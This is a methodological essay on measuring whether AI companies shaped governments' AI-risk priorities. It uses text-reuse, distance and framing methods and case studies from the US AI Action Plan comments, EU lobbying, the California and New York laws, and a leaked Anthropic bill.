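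Six documents are very few for checking a rare category. About one US federal document in 18 in the later analysis mentions misalignment, so a random sample of six would contain no mention of it about 70 per cent of the time. Another difficulty for anyone studying company influence is that the coder was a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose influence is in question. There is no evidence that the model's coding is biased towards Anthropic's view of risk, but a researcher could check cheaply by having a rival's model and some people code a sample with many mentions of misuse and misalignment.

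In the pilot, the most covered risks were governance failure, attacks on AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human effort. Weapons-related misuse and misalignment were in neither group.

The high score for governance failure is suspect. Under the coding rules, a document that describes a committee or a reporting duty does not count unless it also describes how those arrangements might fail. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to find too much coverage wherever governance language appears, and policy documents are full of it. Some of the score therefore probably comes from passages that only describe governance arrangements. If a researcher turns counts into shares, this inflation also makes the other risks look smaller.

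Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal, so the map cannot show whether the British or Japanese government ranks risks as the US government does. The MIT AI Risk Initiative took its 2026 snapshot on 23 March, while a systematic validation study was still under way and the data were being spot-checked.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) dealt with this weakness by analysing only the 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The model had given each document one of three scores for each risk: no coverage, minimal coverage (a brief mention with no specific remedy) or good coverage (clear measures, typically a paragraph or more). The team defined a risk's breadth as the share of documents that mention it, and its depth as the share of those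 documents that give it good coverage. The table gives both figures for selected risks, with breadth calculated from the team's counts.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems' security (2.2) | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure (6.5) | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
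| Fraud, scams and manipulation (4.2) | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation and surveillance (4.1) | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.3) | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Misalignment (7.1) | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |

Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons clearly outranks misalignment. About three times as many documents mention it, and nearly five times as many treat it in detail. This is some of the best available evidence for the second link in the claim about companies, that governments gave misuse a leading place, but it supports a narrower statement than people usually make. Of the 24 risks, this kind of misuse is only the tenth most mentioned, behind privacy, fraud and unreliability, though it ranks third for depth of treatment.

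Even without lobbying, governments could address misuse in more depth than misalignment. Hung and colleagues observe that risks which fit established regulatory categories tend to get more operational detail. Governments had rules on weapons and computer crime long before they had any on AI, so someone drafting a bill on misuse can borrow remedies that someone writing about misalignment would have to invent.

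The 684 documents are limited evidence of governments' priorities. They include proposals as well as enacted measures, so a bill that one senator introduced and nobody debated counts as much as a law. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their measure as documentary attention. The published totals also combine six years, which hides any change over time. A researcher could divide the same data by date, office and legal status, then compare the misuse share in executive documents before and after a particular round of lobbying. Hung and colleagues also note that the collection may omit classified national security documents, where prior official concern about weapons would most likely appear.

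### When words and resources disagree

Governments can announce priorities in documents and never fund them, so it helps to measure four other things: the money assigned to each risk, the staff who work on it, the tests the government runs and the duties it makes binding. Each measure has its own distortion. Budgets rarely label spending by type of AI risk, and they lag decisions by a year or more. Staff numbers depend on whom an office can recruit. Counting tests favours risks that are easy to test for, so fifty short quizzes about chemistry would outweigh one long study of whether a model deceives its supervisors. Binding duties show what a government could get through its legal process, which is not always what it most wanted.

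Measuring priority by a government's policy text can give a very different result from measuring it by binding orders, as with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Plan is advisory and has no force of law, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out. On the day it came out, the White House also issued three executive orders that do bind federal agencies, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI technology. Misuse gets a good deal of attention in the Plan but almost none in the orders.

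The Plan also gives much of its work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose staff and budget had been cut, according to the IAPP. Officials may have been sincere even though they said more while resources shrank, since the White House may have meant to restore the money or move work from elsewhere. But a study of the Plan's text can only measure the administration's stated priorities, which may not match what it funded.

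A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which of these outcomes companies supposedly influenced. If a developer's briefing led officials to add a page on biological weapons to a strategy, but spending and staffing did not change, the developer influenced the document. That is a much smaller effect than "shaped the government's priorities" suggests. If spending on misuse rose while public documents hardly mentioned it, that would fit a security agency acting on its own concerns better than a successful public campaign by companies.

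### What companies emphasised in 2025

The best single source on companies' risk priorities is the 10,068 responses to the White House's request for comments on the Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted them with AI models and read 45 closely. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology firms and venture capitalists, and 9,318 from what they called civil society.

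Each comment could receive two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed about 99 per cent of the time on the type of organisation and about 85 per cent on the worldview. The team used Gemini for the full set because it was cheaper, so Google's model classified Google's own submission. Agreement between the two models does not show that either classified the comments as a person would, although the team did correct some errors by hand.

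The model's instructions make the worldviews hard to use as a measure of risk priority. They define a safety advocate as someone who worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which could mean misuse or misalignment. They list "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and national security hawks. They also require the model to label a comment as hawkish if it stresses American leadership in international competition. That leadership was already official policy, so some comments labeled hawkish may have stressed it out of courtesy.

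"Civil society" is also an unusual category. It includes individuals, universities and charities, but also large non-technology companies and every trade association, even those representing technology firms. The US Chamber of Commerce is in the same group as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Comparing this group with Big Tech will understate the difference between business and everyone else.

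The close reading is more useful because it shows how little the developers had in common. Carvão and colleagues describe OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, who mainly wanted fast development, new infrastructure and a single federal rulebook in place of state laws. Microsoft and IBM talked more about trust and voluntary standards. The industry's submissions rarely advocated for safety, with Anthropic's the notable exception. Anthropic wanted government testing and export controls on some models, whereas Meta opposed export controls on open models.

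This counts against the idea that developers as a group persuaded the US government to worry about misuse, since most of them were talking about other things in spring 2025. The idea fits Anthropic much better, and it fits some investors in a different way. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, urged the government to "punish the bad actors" and avoid speculative rules on developers. This is the self-serving misuse framing that critics have in mind, but the firm was asking for less government activity before any harm occurred, not for a programme of misuse testing.

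### Whether the Action Plan matched the companies

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the same public comments with the finished Plan. They grouped the comments by type of writer, such as individuals, academics and the private sector, and used topic modelling, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text each set accounts for. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effect on life, while other groups wrote more about its development. The Plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development, and gave less room to individuals' concerns.

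The finding is important, but company influence is only one of several explanations that predict it. The government had already pointed writers towards security in its request, and companies with policy staff are more likely than private citizens to answer the questions they are asked. If the Plan then covered the topics the government had announced, it would match the companies' letters even if nobody in the White House had read them.

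The IAPP's comparison complicates the result. The IAPP read the 755 comments from organisations and used its judgement to sort the Plan's proposals into those that followed common requests and those that seemed to come from the administration itself. The proposals to invest in AI education, data centres and public-private collaboration followed common requests. The Plan went further than the comments on semiconductors, export controls and the role of the Defense Department, and in its attack on "woke AI", which few organisations had made a priority. It left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses.

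Both comparisons can be right because they measure different things. Karakanta and colleagues compared topics, not positions. Anthropic and Meta both wrote about export controls and wanted opposite policies, yet a topic model could place both close to a Plan with a section on the subject. A government can also share companies' interest in security and still go well beyond what they asked for. The IAPP's findings suggest that this happened on some security questions, which supports officials' prior concern, rather than company influence, as the explanation for those priorities.

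Topic profiles can also look alike when documents have little in common. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calculated the share of each of ten topics in US and European AI policies. One text was the Action Plan's section on interpretability, which is research into how AI systems work internally and could help to reveal misalignment. Another was the executive order on exporting American AI technology. The two texts had identical shares, to two decimal places, for six of the ten topics, and the largest topic made up 26 per cent of one and 22 per cent of the other. A researcher who relied on those profiles would conclude that the two texts expressed nearly the same priority.

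### Measures of closeness

Once a researcher has trustworthy codes, the simplest measure of closeness is the distance between a group's position and the outcome. The score by Schneider and Baltz that Dür reviews does this on a single scale. With several risks, the same idea works on shares:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |g_k - c_k|$$

Here $g_k$ is the percentage of the government's risk passages that concern risk $k$, and $c_k$ is the same percentage for the company. $D$ is the percentage of passages that would have to change category for the two sets of percentages to match. It is 0 if the government and the company give every risk the same weight, and 100 if they share no concerns.

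A paired comparison, another approach that Dür discusses, asks which of two groups came closer to getting its way. In its simplest form, for groups with positions $A$ and $B$ and an outcome $O$, it is a subtraction:

$$\text{advantage of A over B} = |B - O| - |A - O|$$

A positive result means that A's position was closer to the final policy. The researcher does not need to know where the government started, which helps when early drafts are secret. But because the measure ignores the starting point, a group that asks for what officials already intended will always score as closer.

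Hand coding is slow, and some researchers have tried to work out positions from word counts alone. The political scientists Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch designed Wordfish for this purpose in 2008, to place political parties on a scale by their manifestos. It models the expected number of times, $\lambda_{ij}$, that word $j$ appears in document $i$:

$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j\theta_i$$

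The term $\alpha_i$ adjusts for document length, and $\psi_j$ for how common each word is. The term $\theta_i$ is the document's position on the scale, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly the word separates the two ends of the scale. A computer finds the values that best fit the word counts. These values don't show what the scale is about, so the researcher has to infer that from the words with the largest $\beta$.

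Heike Klüver brought the method to the study of lobbying in 2009. She applied it to a European proposal to limit carbon dioxide emissions from cars, and its results agreed well with hand coding. Adriana Bunea and Raimondas Ibenskas objected in 2015 that lobbying documents often do not meet the method's assumptions. Groups choose which parts of a proposal to discuss and write in different styles, so they may use different words even when they hold the same position. Klüver defended the method in a published reply.

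For the Action Plan comments, the objection looks serious. According to the IAPP, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in worried about copyright, while companies wrote about energy, chips and regulation. The strongest contrast in vocabulary would probably be between artists' rights and infrastructure. The Plan does not mention copyright, so Wordfish would probably place it near the companies, and the result would not measure concern about misuse or misalignment. A researcher could reduce the problem by scaling only the passages that human coders had marked as about risk, but many submissions would then be too short to scale reliably.

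*Frame congruence* fits the claim about companies more closely. In a 2015 article, Frida Boräng and Daniel Naurin used interviews with lobbyists and European Commission officials to compare how the two groups framed the same legislative proposals. They looked at whether both sides emphasised the same aspects of an issue, even if they wanted different policies. For example, an official and a lobbyist might both see a proposal as being about jobs but disagree about whether to adopt it.

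The distinction is useful for AI because a developer that opposes mandatory testing and an official who favours it may both think of AI risk as a problem of terrorists and hackers. If the official got that view from the developer, the developer's framing succeeded even though it lost the vote. Measuring distance to the outcome would miss this. To apply the method, a researcher would ask officials, developers and security agencies the same open question about what is at stake, then have coders label the answers without knowing who gave them. In interviews after the event, people tend to remember their views as more settled than they were. Congruence also measures only agreement, so it can't show who persuaded whom.

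All of these measures can suggest that a company had influence when it had none. In an invented example, a government publishes an AI strategy and revises it a year later. Coders calculate what percentage of the risk passages in each version cover each subject, and do the same for papers from a developer, a security agency and a consumer group.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Other risks | Distance from first strategy | Distance from revised strategy |
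|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy | 30 | 20 | 50 | – | 30 |
| Revised strategy | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30 | – |
| Developer | 70 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Security agency | 65 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 5 |
| Consumer group | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15 | 45 |

The government has moved 30 points towards the developer and 30 points away from the consumer group. In a paired comparison of the distances, it is now 35 points closer to the developer than to the consumer group (45 − 10). In interviews, the officials would talk about hackers and poisons much as the developer's lobbyist does.

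Suppose the security agency discovered extremists asking a chatbot about toxins, and ministers rewrote the strategy after a secret briefing. Nobody had opened the developer's submission, so it had no influence. A measure of how closely priorities match would still count it as a clear success, because the developer happened to ask for roughly what the agency wanted.

The table gives slight evidence for the correct answer, since the revised strategy is 5 points closer to the agency than to the developer. But the strategy has 100 risk passages, so a coder who moved five of them from misalignment to misuse would make the two distances equal. Coders usually disagree about such passages often enough that they could not tell whether the agency or the developer had succeeded.

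## Comparing company submissions with official texts

A developer and a security agency may want the same policy, but they rarely write the same sentences. Shared wording can therefore suggest a source when shared positions and topics can't. *Text reuse* is wording that matches an earlier document exactly or with slight changes. It may be the only public trace of influence in cases like the White House's AI Action Plan, where officials were free to reuse commenters' words without attribution.

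In a text-reuse study, the researcher collects and cleans the documents, then picks out pairs worth comparing. A computer matches their wording, and the researcher removes stock phrases and reads the remaining matches. The researcher's choices before and after the matching largely determine the result.

### Preparing the documents

Researchers need dated copies of the companies' submissions, the government's request for comments, every available draft and the final text. They also need older official papers on the same subject, because officials may have taken a phrase from those rather than from a company. They should include trade associations' submissions too. In comments on US AI policy, Tran and colleagues found that these associations cited legal and government sources more often than individual businesses did, so a company's most legalistic wording may appear in an association's submission.

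Researchers can easily miss submissions at this stage. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, collected 786,197 comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that 57 per cent consisted only of an attached file. Organisations often comment this way, so a researcher who downloads only the text typed into the web form will miss many of their submissions. Other comments never go online, and Tran and colleagues had to request some of the comments they studied under freedom-of-information law.

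Cleaning the submissions means removing page headers, reference lists, punctuation and any questions repeated from the government's request. Tran and colleagues also removed duplicate form letters, and they show two nearly identical ones about copyright, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from a small business owner with clients in the entertainment industry. A study of influence should keep one copy of each form letter and note how many people sent it, since officials may respond to the number.

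Comparing every passage with every other takes a lot of computation when the collection is large. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, split every version of every bill in the US Congress of 2009–10 into 119,704 sections, which makes 7.2 billion possible pairs. They kept only pairs that shared at least five strings of ten words, ignoring strings that appeared more than 100 times, which cut the total to about 1.6 million. An AI consultation is much smaller. Comparing the 10,068 responses on the Action Plan with a plan divided into 100 passages takes about a million comparisons, so a researcher could skip the filter and avoid losing matches to it.

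### Matching the wording

The simplest approach is to search for exact strings of words, of some minimum length, that appear in both texts. Reporters for USA Today and the Arizona Republic set the minimum at six words in a study of US state bills, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a newsroom that worked with them. They first reduced each word to its stem, so that "walks" and "walking" both became "walk". A shorter minimum catches more copying but also more coincidental matches. Even six words can be too few, since "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons" is a six-word phrase that anyone writing about the subject might use.

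Exact matching fails when an editor changes a word in the middle of a phrase. Smith-Waterman local alignment, an algorithm from 1981 for comparing genetic sequences, tolerates small changes. The version in Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector*, a tool for tracing the origins of US state bills, adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each word that differs or is missing from one text. Here are two invented sentences:

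- Developer: "Developers should test models for biological weapons risks before public release."
- Government: "Agencies will test frontier models for biological weapons risks before release."

| Developer's word | Government's word | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | test | +2 | 2 |
| – | frontier | −1 | 1 |
| models | models | +2 | 3 |
| for | for | +2 | 5 |
| biological | biological | +2 | 7 |
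| weapons | weapons | +2 | 9 |
| risks | risks | +2 | 11 |
| before | before | +2 | 13 |
| public | – | −1 | 12 |
| release | release | +2 | 14 |

The longest exact string the two sentences share is six words, "models for biological weapons risks before", so a search for six-word strings would find the passage, but a search for longer ones would miss it. Alignment also recovers the words at either end.

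To find the best alignment, the computer fills in a grid with one text along each side. The score in the cell for word $i$ of one text and word $j$ of the other is

$$H(i,j) = \max\{0,\; H(i-1,j-1) + s(i,j),\; H(i-1,j) - 1,\; H(i,j-1) - 1\}$$

where $s(i,j)$ is 2 if the words match and −1 if they don't. The second option in the brackets pairs the two words, and the last two skip a word in one of the texts. The zero lets the score start again whenever it would turn negative, so unrelated text around a copied passage doesn't count against it. This is why the method can find one borrowed page in a 900-page bill. A comparison of whole documents would barely register it.

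A score of 14 is very low. The Detector produced a decent set of matches at scores above 100, which require more than 50 matching words. Wilkerson and colleagues scored characters instead of words, adding 2 points per match. They subtracted 5 points for starting a gap and half a point for each character in it, so an editor's insertion of 30 characters lowers the score by 20 points, which cancels ten matching characters. Their threshold was 1,046 points, which requires at least 523 matching characters.

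The researchers chose that threshold by having people read 3,400 matched passages from the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. Only about 16 per cent contained the same policy idea. The largest group was boilerplate, such as clauses that set up commissions or require reports. In a first test, the method found 97 per cent of the shared ideas, but about 35 of every 100 passages it flagged were false alarms, most of them boilerplate. The researchers then trained it on more examples of boilerplate.

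People still have to read the matches, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but lowers the Detector's score by only one point. Similarly, Fan and Yao used a computer measure of similarity to sort changes in EPA rules, and blind checks by human readers showed that it could not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones. Readers in an AI study should therefore record whether the two passages contain the same request before learning who wrote each one.

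### Subtracting the government's own words

Whichever algorithm a researcher uses, the most important correction is to remove wording the government had already used. For example, OpenAI and Google both quoted President Trump's phrase about AI dominance in their submissions on the Action Plan. Any later official text that repeated the phrase would match both submissions, even though the companies had taken it from the president.

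The researcher deletes from the list of matches every phrase that had already appeared in the government's request, its drafts or its older papers. The remaining matches still need a baseline, because two long documents on one subject will share some wording by accident. The best baseline comes from pairs of submissions and official texts in which copying was impossible. For example, the submission may have been written after officials finished their text but before they published it, or it may have gone only to a different government and stayed confidential.

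The unrelated pairs should resemble the real ones in length, subject and date, and the researcher must make the same deletions from both sets. Matching the dates matters more now that lobbyists and officials may draft with the same AI models, which could put the same phrase in both texts without either side copying the other.

In this invented example, a researcher compares a government's final AI strategy with a long submission from a developer and a short one from a university research centre. The figures are counts of six-word phrases.

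| | Developer | Research centre |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the final strategy | 120 | 64 |
| Already in the government's request or draft | 83 | 40 |
| Already in older official security papers | 12 | 5 |
| Names of laws and agencies, and stock phrases | 7 | 4 |
| Remainder | 18 | 15 |
| Average remainder in 200 unrelated pairs | 11 | 4 |
| Excess over chance | 7 | 11 |

After the correction, the research centre appears to have influenced the wording more than the developer did, although the developer's influence first seemed nearly twice as large. Suppose that 24 of the developer's 200 unrelated pairs had a remainder of 18 or more. Chance alone would then produce a match this large about 12 per cent of the time. If only one of the research centre's unrelated pairs reached 15, its match is much harder to dismiss as chance.

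The research centre's 15 phrases might all come from a single sentence, because a copied sentence of 20 words contains 15 overlapping six-word strings. The researcher should therefore merge overlapping strings and report the number of separate passages. The number of submissions searched also matters. If one unrelated pair in 200 has a match this large, a search through the 755 organisations' comments on the Action Plan would find about four by chance.

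Subtracting the wording of the request for comments can also remove evidence of real influence. If a developer persuaded officials before they wrote the request, the request would already contain the developer's wording, and the researcher would delete it as the government's own. To address this, the researcher can compare the request in the same way with whatever companies had published or sent to officials before it.

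### What the method found in legislatures

Most experience with text reuse comes from American lawmaking, where copying is often legitimate and easy to find. Wilkerson and colleagues traced the Affordable Care Act's language to earlier bills because the law's official history was nearly useless. The bill began as a six-page proposal on mortgage help for members of the armed forces, and the Senate later replaced its contents. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 shared language with earlier bills. The paper reports 204 such bills in its results but 232 in its discussion. Only four of the 204 became law themselves.

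About a quarter of the earlier bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act. A researcher who looked only at votes would have missed the Republican contribution. But Wilkerson and colleagues say that text reuse "cannot establish causality". For one provision, on breaks for nursing mothers at work, they had better evidence than matching words, because Representative Carolyn Maloney's website said the provision came from her bill. They could also be fairly sure about the direction of copying, because the Act's health care text had no earlier version that other bills could have copied. Most laws and most government AI strategies do have earlier versions, which makes the direction harder to establish.

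Other studies start from lobbyists' drafts. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of businesses and conservative state legislators, writes model bills that any state can adopt. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. It estimated that 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones came from these proposals, about 0.8 per cent of all bills introduced and 0.7 per cent of all those enacted. Bills derived from ALEC's proposals were therefore no more likely to pass than others.

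USA Today and its partners compared more than 2,100 model bills with nearly a million pieces of state legislation and reported a similar number, at least 10,000 copied bills over eight years. They scored each bill out of 100 for its similarity to a model bill and counted only those that scored 80 or more. They estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cutoff were probably copies, so a lower cutoff could have doubled the reported figure.

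Why officials copied a company's text matters as much as how much they copied. Hertel-Fernandez argues in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* that lawmakers rely on business proposals when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathise with business. A legislator who already wants lighter regulation might borrow a company's text just to save a month's drafting. Officials who are short of AI expertise could copy a developer's paragraph on biological weapons for the same reason. Text reuse would show where the paragraph came from, but the strategy might have included the risk anyway.

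### Whether public comments are the right place to look

Researchers study public comments mainly because they are available. US agencies must consider comments before they issue a binding rule, and they often discuss them in the final document. But an agency can mention a company's comment without following it. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. As Tran and colleagues describe the study, agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that the citations help an agency defend its rule in court while it keeps its own policy.

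An older study, the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. This doesn't contradict Love's less encouraging result, because the two studies count different things. More than half of the requests to clarify wording led to a change, but requests to change policy succeeded significantly less often. Researchers who measure text reuse could therefore mistake a company's success in clarifying definitions for success in setting priorities.

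Fan and Yao looked at individual duties within 36 major EPA rulemakings. Agencies revised 69 per cent of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. Among duties in the same rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the revisions were to duties that no commenter had addressed. Officials evidently had other reasons to change their drafts, so crediting commenters with every change they would have welcomed would overstate their influence.

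The evidence on AI is thinner still. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses in comments of the same length, though individuals gave fewer. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their statistical models showed no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how often they cited themselves. Thirty-eight commenters of several kinds made 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those commenters' reports would be good candidates for a reuse search, because a phrase or test result that only one organisation has published is easy to trace.

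Many of the proposals in the study never led to a regulation, so there was no outcome to compare the comments with. Requests for information like the one on the Action Plan also provide weaker evidence than proposed rules, because officials publish no draft for commenters to change and do not have to explain what they did with the answers.

Some of the most useful exchanges happen outside written consultation. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes how the European Commission quickly prepared several packages of legal simplification, holding targeted online meetings attended mostly by people from interest organisations. If a company's argument changed an official's mind in one of these meetings, a comparison of written submissions would not show it.

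### OpenAI's 2022 paper to EU officials

Private documents can fill some of this gap. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials at the European Commission and the Council of the EU a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. TIME obtained it under freedom-of-information rules and published it the following June. According to Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, OpenAI recommended dropping an amendment that would have classed an AI system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment.

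A text-reuse program would find no match here because OpenAI had asked officials to delete words, which leaves no shared wording. The sequence of events and the precision of the request suggest influence, but neither is conclusive. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on companies that build general-purpose systems. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, which could mean that they wanted its advice or that they already had doubts about the amendment. The Parliament's text was also not yet law, because Parliament still had to negotiate with national governments.

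The paper also shows that a developer can discuss misuse to argue for fewer obligations on itself, rather than to ask the EU to spend more effort on hackers or biological weapons. OpenAI described at length how it kept its systems from being misused, then appeared to suggest that these measures should be enough to keep the systems out of the high-risk category. A researcher who only counted passages on misuse would record the paper as support for making misuse a priority.

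### Company demands and the Digital Omnibus

The most detailed comparison so far of company demands with an official AI text concerns the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and AI laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) puts the Commission's amendments next to extracts from lobbying papers. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts eight major changes in the comparison, seven of which closely match the positions of large technology companies.

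One example shows why a researcher must subtract existing wording. Article 12(5) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation refuse or charge for excessive requests from people who want their data. In August 2025, Google proposed extending this to requests that would take disproportionate effort to answer. The Commission later proposed extending it to people who abuse their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The Google and Commission versions open with the same 18 words, but all 18 already appear in the GDPR, so the match isn't evidence that the Commission copied Google. The words that Google and the Commission added to the existing law share no two-word phrase. The exceptions also differ, although both would make it easier to refuse requests.

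Other matches are closer in substance. Google asked for websites to be allowed to measure their own audiences without asking each visitor for consent, and the Commission proposed an exception for that purpose, in different words. This match is more specific than a shared wish for less regulation, so it is better evidence of influence. But the Commission had already proposed an exception for audience measurement in 2017, so Google's 2025 paper can't have been the original source, though earlier lobbying might have been.

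The campaigners acknowledge one exception. They attribute the proposed loosening of rules on automated decisions mainly to insurers, though they note that technology companies would benefit too. A similar check on the other seven changes would help. The comparison also covers only changes that the Commission made, not demands that it rejected, so a reader can't work out the companies' success rate. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* presents company responses alongside the allegations, and a researcher should code the responses as well.

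The strongest match on AI is the delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Two industry associations had asked for these duties to start at least 12 months after the relevant technical standards or guidance were ready. The Trump administration also wanted a delay. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies got something they wanted, but the delay only affects when the rules apply, so it is little evidence of whether the EU ranks misuse above misalignment.

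### California's wording in New York's law

Governments also copy from one another. A London School of Economics article (2015) on American states' "copy and paste" legislation questioned whether states that pass the same interest-group bill are still independent laboratories for policy. The Legislative Influence Detector's main example is a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill that almost perfectly matches a 2012 Louisiana bill. The match alone doesn't show whether Wisconsin copied Louisiana or both copied an advocacy group.

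AI law now has a similar case. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to follow California's framework, and much of the act's wording now comes from SB 53.

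If New York's law resembles a paper from Anthropic, the two may both have drawn on California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it was enacted. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If the quoted phrase appeared in both a developer's letter to Albany and New York's law, the match would not be evidence that the letter had any effect, because the phrase could have come from SB 53 in both cases.

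The right baseline for New York is therefore SB 53 together with the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June. Only wording that appears in neither could have come from later lobbying. For instance, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72-hour deadline was already in New York's June bill, but comparing only the two final laws would wrongly suggest that it was added later.

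This correction removes copied words but doesn't account for every kind of influence. A company that wanted the same rules in both states could have lobbied New York to adopt California's text without supplying any wording itself. A text-reuse analysis would trace every sentence to California's law and miss the lobbying. Researchers should also not treat the two laws as evidence that two governments independently reached the same view of AI risk.

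The wording can be traced further back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom wrote before SB 53 took its final form. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions, at least a quarter of them from industry. It summarised the feedback without saying who had made which point. Some respondents published their submissions, so a researcher can compare those with the changes between the draft and the final report. To compare the rest, the researcher would need the respondents to share what they sent.

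### A test using the leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let evaluators test AI models without a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten.

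The leak gives researchers a dated company text to compare with bills that members of Congress have yet to introduce, which is much better than trying to reconstruct influence years later. Researchers first save the draft and remove every phrase that had already appeared in federal bills, in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, or in executive orders. Phrases from Anthropic's earlier publications can stay, but researchers should mark them, because a congressional aide could have found them without seeing the draft. Researchers then publish the list of remaining phrases and the score that would count as a match.

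New bills fall into three periods:

- Bills introduced before Anthropic began circulating the draft can't have copied it, so they show how much overlap to expect by chance. If one of them matches closely, Anthropic may have copied from Congress.
- Bills introduced while the draft was still confidential are the most informative. Their sponsors could not have read it in Politico, so a distinctive match would suggest that they had received it from Anthropic or from someone else who had it.
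- After publication anyone could have copied the draft, including opponents who wanted to amend it. A match then shows where the words came from but not that Anthropic had persuaded anyone.

Researchers could use Anthropic's promised revision for another test. If the company again circulates its wording privately, and a later bill contains phrases found only in the revision, the bill's sponsors probably had contact with Anthropic after the leak. To check, researchers would need a copy of the revision, which may require another leak or a cooperative congressional office.

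To test the claim about risk priorities, the researcher should concentrate on the parts of each bill that define which dangers count as catastrophic. If a new bill borrowed Anthropic's procedure for going to court and defined the risks quite differently, the company would have influenced enforcement, but there would be no sign that it had changed what Congress worries about. Finding no match would be weaker evidence against influence than a match would be for it, because legislative lawyers routinely rewrite outside drafts.

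### Borrowed ideas and missing risks

A government can adopt a company's idea in entirely new words. The Detector's makers acknowledge that it misses bills rewritten to avoid detection, and USA Today's method also missed ideas that legislators put in their own words. The effort of rewriting used to give people a reason to keep the original wording, but an AI model can now paraphrase a submission in seconds.

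One solution is to have people or AI models code ideas rather than words. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a study of whether activists changed US agencies' rules, looks for cases where a draft rule does not mention environmental justice, activists raise it in their comments, and the final rule then addresses it. In those cases, public pressure may have mattered. The study made this kind of comparison by hand for a random sample of 182 rulemakings. A researcher could do the same for the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons if the government published a draft. A change between the draft and final texts could still have another cause, such as a security briefing that officials received during the comment period.

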